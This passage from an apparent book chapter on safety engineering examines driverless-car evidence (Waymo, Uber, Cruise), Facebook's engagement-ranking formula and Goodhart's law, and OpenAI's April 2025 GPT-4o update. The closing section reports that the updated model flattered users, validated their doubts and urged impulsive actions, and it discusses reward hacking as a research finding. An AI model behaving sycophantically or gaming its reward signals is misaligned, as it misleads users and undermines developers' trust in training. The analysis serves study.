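Human drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Cars with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death (ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million). Driverless cars would therefore have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

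Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate this before releasing their cars. Waymo has since covered nearly the same distance with cars it had already released. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a pace of 4 million miles a week in March, and at that rate the cars would have passed 275 million miles within days.

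But the formula applies only if nobody died, and at least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. The Waymo cars seem not to have caused these deaths. But the human rate includes every death regardless of fault, so leaving these deaths out would be fair only if similar deaths were also removed from the human rate.

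With two deaths, Waymo would need about 578 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too close to two to support a conclusion. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere between 0.1 and 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to show a significant difference in deaths, and does not report them separately.

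Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 42 years at Waymo's pace in March. It will take longer if the cars are safer than human drivers.

### What the crash record supports

Injuries are far more common than deaths, and here the evidence is strong. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

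| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

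Waymo does best at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It does worst in rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169 for human drivers, perhaps because careful driving can't stop other people from running into its cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers, reported 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

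The choice of human benchmark affects these figures. The human crash data come from police records, and people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

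The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers as well as people in old cars. It is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo makes roads safer, but it is a low standard for a machine. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. They had 90% fewer than people driving recent-model cars, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

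For individual crashes, Waymo also compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver, which is a harder standard. In January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph. Based on its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

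Critics mostly object to how much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Quartz, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports calls for more independent evaluation. It also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that there have been few severe crashes. Outsiders can check much of the evidence, because Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes the data behind its comparisons. But when Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it marks the severity of that crash as unknown. The count includes only three serious crashes, so three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

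The record also leaves out some kinds of harm. It compares crashes on ordinary streets, not freeways. It pools many versions of the software, so a bad release that lasts two months hardly changes the total. It counts only collisions in which something touched a Waymo, so a car that blocks an ambulance or drives past a school bus while children are crossing isn't counted unless a collision results. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found several such problems, including disrupted emergency work.

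### Uber's one-second delay

The best-known failures of driverless cars involve rules that looked sensible when engineers wrote them. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and kept changing the label. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road away from marked crossings.

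The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because a test car that brakes hard at every false alarm is dangerous too. The safety driver was supposed to act during that second, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at full force as soon as the software registered the emergency, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

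Like Boeing, Uber had relied on a person to respond immediately without making sure that one actually would. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

Uber removed the delay, left Volvo's braking on and put two people in each car. It also changed the software to remember an object's path when the object's label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. Uber told the NTSB that in a replay of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber agreed to sell the business in December 2020 without having offered driverless rides, and nobody learned how the repaired system would have handled other unexpected situations.

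### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

A car that has been in a minor collision should usually move out of traffic. Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors, built this rule into its cars. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

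Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman, although a camera still showed her legs. A human driver would have known that someone might be under the car. The pull-over rule needed an exception for that case, but the software lacked the information to apply one.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash. It estimated that the old rule could have caused another serious injury about once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so by that estimate the company had a 5% to 39% chance of discovering the fault on the road. Analysts might have found it without waiting for a crash by asking when moving the car would be unsafe. Analysts using Leveson's STPA method ask this kind of question about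 every control action.

Cruise's conduct afterwards did more to end its service than the fault did. The company did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permits. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped paying for the taxi project that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, so this repair never had a real test either.

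### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped, but in the autumn of 2025 some drove off while children were still getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software had long contained a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a stopped Waymo as blocking the bus and moved the car to clear the way. The danger came from combining the new predictions with the old rule, though the new prediction method may well have been better for ordinary traffic.

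Waymo puts every release through its safety process, and this one passed. The fault was rare. Waymo linked 12 citations to it over seven weeks, or about one per million miles at the rate the fleet was driving that year. Testing may also have missed it because cars testing new software in June and July encounter few school buses.

Engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, though no collision had occurred.

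The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports the Austin school district's count of 20 citations by 1 December, and Education Week (2026) reports 23 incidents there by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before August, the new prediction software can't have caused those, and Waymo's explanation was incomplete.

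A later incident had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop, and it would have done better without the human check that the company had added for safety.

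In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, but several months without a citation would still be progress. The November 2025 update did not stop the violations, but later changes may have, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the defect is fixed.

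### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as one where everyone stops and takes turns, and it says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, under a rule Waymo had adopted as a precaution when its fleet was small.

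A power cut makes many cars send questions to the remote centre at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 60 questions arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes, probably in a traffic lane. Every car relies on the same remote centre as a safeguard, so the power cut weakens that safeguard for all of them at once.

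SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Stanford CIS points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His description fits the evidence, since each car was following a cautious rule and the company had not provided enough help for all of them to follow it at once.

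Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also gave its emergency dispatchers more training and began sorting requests by urgency. At a public hearing in March, it declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would add more. Without that ratio, outsiders can't calculate how large an emergency the system could handle.

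On 4 July 2026, stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock, this time around the holiday celebrations, and the mayor asked the state for stricter rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The traffic lights had not failed, so the incident is not evidence against Waymo's update for power cuts. But Waymo had not solved the wider problem of many cars stalling together.

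### Withdrawing from difficult roads

When Waymo can't repair the software quickly, it can shrink the operating domain. In 2026 it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Later that year it recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Again, it restricted the cars first, by taking them off freeways.

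Waymo's cars later returned to freeways, but on 17 November 2026 the DMV barred them from all freeways in California. Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reports that the agency cited cars entering active construction zones and ignoring police, called this an "imminent hazard to public safety", and will keep the ban until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems. At the least, Waymo had not convinced the regulator that its repair worked. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

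Shrinking the domain is a quick and dependable fix when the new boundary is easy to recognise. Waymo's maps, for example, distinguish freeways from city streets. Floods, power cuts and roadworks are harder to exclude because they appear inside the approved area, often without warning, and a car must recognise them before it can avoid them. When a storm flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area, so it did not have to rely on each car to recognise deep water.

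## Social media ranking: an objective met and an outcome missed

Judging whether a social network leaves its users better off is much harder than judging whether a taxi hit someone, but the company running the network still has to decide which post each user sees first.

According to Meta, which owns Facebook, the ranking system gathers the posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages and uses thousands of signals to predict how the user will respond to them. A formula turns these predictions into a score for each post, and the scores set the order of the posts. The formula expresses the system's objective. Facebook changed the formula in January 2018.

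In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that started conversations, such as a friend asking for advice, and show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The company said it wanted this outcome, and it needed a proxy for it.

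### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes internal documents showing that staff put together the first version in just over a month. Each interaction earned points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
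| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists the same values except for replies to invitations, which it puts at 5 or 30 depending on the kind of reply. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it contained roughly five different words. Ten such comments between strangers earned 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, whether the strangers were comforting or insulting one another.

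The weights came partly from a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also came from experiments in which Facebook gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The company had its own reasons to want more posts, since comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Many of the people Facebook polled put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text counted five times as much as a like.

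The change largely worked as a business measure. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time there, but reports conflict on whether they did. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, while Metz quotes a 2019 research note that lists time spent on the feed among the things that rose.

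### What the points rewarded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One of them, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. Facebook's researchers looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and also found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

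Political parties told the company similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new formula. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning.

These complaints are limited as evidence. BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts in autumn 2017, before the change and during a crisis over Catalan independence.

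Facebook's own tests are more convincing, because the company changed the formula and observed what happened. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would keep commenting on it and sharing it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, giving this part less weight for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

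The company also lowered the value of the "angry" emoji from 5 points to 1.5 and then to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The Cato Institute objects that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the emoji weights promoted far more affection than anger. That is true overall, but the harm could still be concentrated in the posts that drew angry reactions. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that such posts were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

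Facebook also had a safeguard that could halve a post's score when the system classified the post as bad. This pushed most bad posts far down the feed, but it failed for a few posts with scores as high as a billion, because half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes would have outweighed their benefits. He did not discuss the weights. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for political polarisation, but neither man answered the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the formula rewarded outrage.

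### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Facebook's formula was open to all of them:

- **Selecting for error.** A proxy is never a perfect guide to the outcome. The posts with the highest scores will include many that the formula overrates.
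- **Going to extremes.** Five comments under a holiday photo probably mean that friends are talking. Five thousand under a post about race probably mean something else.
- **Confusing cause and effect.** Close friends comment on each other's posts, but making people comment more needn't bring them closer.
- **Gaming.** Publishers and parties learn what earns points and produce more of it.

Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings face the same risks. Gaming is especially troublesome for a safety engineer because it changes W, the facts about the world that the specification relies on. In 2017, a comment may have been a fairly good sign of a worthwhile conversation, because nobody yet had a reason to provoke comments to earn points.

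### When an objective leaves something out

Goodhart's law doesn't indicate how much harm a bad proxy can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions there is no limit. They assume the following:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
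3. The machine's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of them.
4. The machine keeps going until its objective is as high as the resources allow. How it searches doesn't matter.
5. For any level of value *u*, the achievable states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*.

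The theorem is that for any value *u*, however low, the machine will end up in a state worth no more than *u* if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For any value *u*, the set of achievable states worth at least *u* is closed and bounded, so some state in it has the highest score on the machine's objective. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to increase a measured one. The new state is achievable and scores higher than every state in the set, so it must be worth less than *u*. A machine that keeps raising its score will therefore eventually reach a state worth less than *u*.

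Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a feed like Facebook's to illustrate the problem. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and to represent users' limited attention, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cap the sum of their squares at 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

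Suppose the feed starts at about (2, 2, 6.8, 6.8), and the system raises the first two attributes equally:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective raises total value at first, because revenue and engagement start low and raising them takes little attention. Total value peaks at 20 and then falls, but the score keeps climbing, so someone who watched only the score would miss the decline.

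Total value stays above its starting level until the score reaches about 13.6, by which point the system has made 94% of its possible progress. The theorem is therefore a warning about very strong optimisation and doesn't imply that a mildly optimised feed will leave people worse off.

The damage in this example also stops at 14.1. Negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. Value can fall without limit only if an omitted attribute can fall without limit and keeps freeing resources as it falls. Suppose *p* is measured, *q* is omitted, and the resource constraint is e^*p* + e^*q* ≤ 2. The highest possible total, *p* + *q*, is 0, reached when both are zero. Cutting *q* to −5 lets *p* rise to 0.690, and cutting *q* to −10 lets it rise by only another 0.003. A machine that maximises *p* will make both cuts, and the total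 drops to −4.3 and then to −9.3.

Few things on a social network can fall without limit. A feed can't be less diverse than one kind of post, and users who are miserable enough can leave. When omitted attributes have lower limits, a related result shows that they all end up at those limits if the process settles. How bad that is depends on the attribute. The limit may be very low for an AI system that controls something people can't leave.

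### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the objective repeatedly as a remedy. At each review, people should work out which attributes would currently add the most value for a given amount of resources, tell the machine to raise those, and let it run briefly before the next review. In the example, a unit of attention devoted to revenue initially adds more than three times as much value as one devoted to well-being. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a unit adds the same value whichever of the four attributes it goes to, so the designers should stop.

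Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of review improves the outcome if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world only slightly between reviews, and leaves people able to correct it. The designers must also know how much each attribute is worth at the margin, which is hard for the attributes they left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as "extremely challenging to measure".

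Another option is to forbid the machine from affecting anything its objective doesn't mention. In the example, this would prevent the feed from raising revenue or engagement, because it already uses all of its users' attention and can raise either only at the expense of something else.

Facebook often revised its objective. By September 2018 it was mixing more video into the ranking in 11 countries, after finding that meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. It also learned that people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) estimates the effect of later changes by comparing reactions to news with those to 21 other pages, including Walmart's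 and the NFL's.

But Facebook judged some revisions by the metric they were meant to correct. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the spring 2020 fix to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. According to her memo, he added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A rule like that blocks any correction that substantially lowers MSI, which probably includes the corrections that matter most. Concern about public relations also distorted the choice of weight for the angry emoji. Before settling on zero, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

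### Did the feed change what people think?

The documents are good evidence of what the formula rewarded. Researchers have altered people's feeds at random to test whether ranking also changes users' attitudes.

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part. Users with this feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts they saw fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

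*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with around 23,000 people that cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Another team reduced the reshared posts in people's feeds, which tests the part of the formula that Facebook's researchers blamed most. This didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

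These results count against the idea that ranking quickly makes individual users more extreme. They are much weaker evidence about the complaints from publishers and parties. A Polish party chooses its posts to suit the feed that nearly everyone sees, and it has no reason to change them because researchers gave a few thousand Americans a different one. An experiment on individual users therefore can't detect how ranking changes what parties and publishers post, however many people take part. Facebook had also adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed.

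In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked about 800 users of Twitter, now X, to rate posts that the engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and posts from their chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, a better proxy than engagement, reduced anger and hostility but may have shown users more posts from their own side.

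In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 X users without the company's help. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and moved them up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The study targeted one kind of post, whereas Meta's experiments changed many things at once, and the effects of some of those changes, such as less incivility and more misinformation, may have cancelled out.

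Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation for the difference. They assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed after they switched. If Facebook's ranking had similar lasting effects, switching it off for three months in 2020 would not have revealed them. Neither switch measurably changed how people felt about the opposing party.

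Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. Researchers who survey people once need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and about 40,000 in each to detect half a point. Questioning the same people beforehand reduces these numbers. A company can count comments every day, but if it revises its formula several times a year, it can't run even these smaller studies for every outcome it might have neglected.

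### The cost of agreeing

Even with better measurement, someone would still have to decide whose idea of a good feed should count. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. He introduced his model in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and published stronger bounds in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

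In the model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, consider *M* objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in and exchange messages until, with high probability, every pair of them expects nearly the same score on every objective, to within a tolerance ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

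*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree.

The agents in this model are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, never lie and never mishear, so real people and machines should find it harder to agree. But the bound describes the worst case, and particular disagreements may be much easier to resolve. The model also assumes that somebody has already written down the objectives. It measures how hard it is to agree on how well the world meets them, and leaves out the difficulty of choosing them, which is what Facebook got wrong.

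The bound alone gives little cause for alarm. For Facebook's nearly three billion users, *N*² is about 9 × 10¹⁸, so getting every user to agree with every other is hopeless. For a panel of 1,000 people it is a million, which is very little data for a computer but a lot for the panel to discuss. Communication becomes unmanageable if *M* is enormous, as it would be if people wanted a separate objective for each of a vast number of situations. Nayebi concludes that nobody should try to encode all human values.

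His results about rare situations matter more for safety engineering. Agents with limited computing power have to learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents differ only about a state that comes up once in a million samples, they will need around a million samples to notice. Nayebi infers that when the number of possible states is large, "reward hacking" is inevitable in some of them, meaning that an AI system will score well in ways its designers didn't want. As with airliners, engineers who know which states are dangerous can examine those directly instead of waiting for them to turn up.

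Nayebi also calculates that two agents of limited ability could need so many steps to agree loosely on a single objective that the number would have trillions of digits. That figure is an upper limit for one procedure, and another might need far fewer steps.

The bounds hardly matter when the objectives are few, only a small group has to agree, and the task has structure that narrows what to check. Nayebi recommends looking for small sets of objectives that nearly everyone accepts. A social network could do this for a few outcomes, such as not promoting threats of violence. But each country's customs and each group's idea of a worthwhile conversation would add more objectives. Facebook was already adjusting its formula for 11 countries within nine months of announcing it.

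## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: changes that passed alone and failed together

Facebook's staff could look up how many points a comment earned. OpenAI also adds up weighted scores, but it uses them to train the neural network behind ChatGPT, and nobody can tell from the finished network how much each score contributed to an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

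Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's pattern of single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Flattery is its most obvious form, but OpenAI reported in its longer account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

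### How OpenAI made an update

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal responses written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, which favours responses that score highly on a set of reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The finished model depends on which signals OpenAI chooses and how much weight it gives each one.

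OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, using a process that looks a lot like modular design. For each update, its staff tested many small changes independently, combined them in a single model and evaluated the result.

The changes in April included better use of users' feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

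OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published no weights and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its account is plausible but unproven. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. If that fully explains the failure, one change caused it and the combination mattered less than OpenAI suggested.

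### A toy example

Two changes can each pass a test alone and fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on each of two added signals that favour pleasing the user. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on each added one. Each added signal gets a weight of 0.25, which is subtracted from the main signal's initial weight of 1.

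| Signals in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Main and one added signal | 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.175 |
| Main and both added signals | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 | −0.050 |

A team that tests either added signal alone will find that training still favours honesty, but adding both makes training favour flattery. The switch happens once the added signals have more than 4/9 (about 44%) of the total weight.

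In this example, each added signal reduces the honest answer's lead by 0.225, and the two effects add up. Testers could predict the failure by subtraction if they recorded the lead, but they would see no warning if they recorded only which answer won. So a failure may appear only in combination because the tests measured the wrong thing, rather than because of the tangled interactions that Perrow and Steinhardt describe.

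The example is also simpler than the real update. OpenAI has described only one new reward signal, so the second signal in the example stands in for the effects of the other changes. In a real training run, the scores also would not stay fixed while the weights change.

### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers at Google had described the general problem ten years earlier. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call it the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs together, so if the values of one input change, the model may use all the others differently. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and the number of rooms. If someone corrects errors in the floor areas and retrains the model, it will probably rely more on area and less on rooms, even though the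 room data is the same. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to training settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

Improving one model can therefore make another worse. If one model supplies a number that is always slightly too high, a second model that uses the number will learn to compensate. If engineers then correct the first model without retraining the second, the second model's predictions will get worse.

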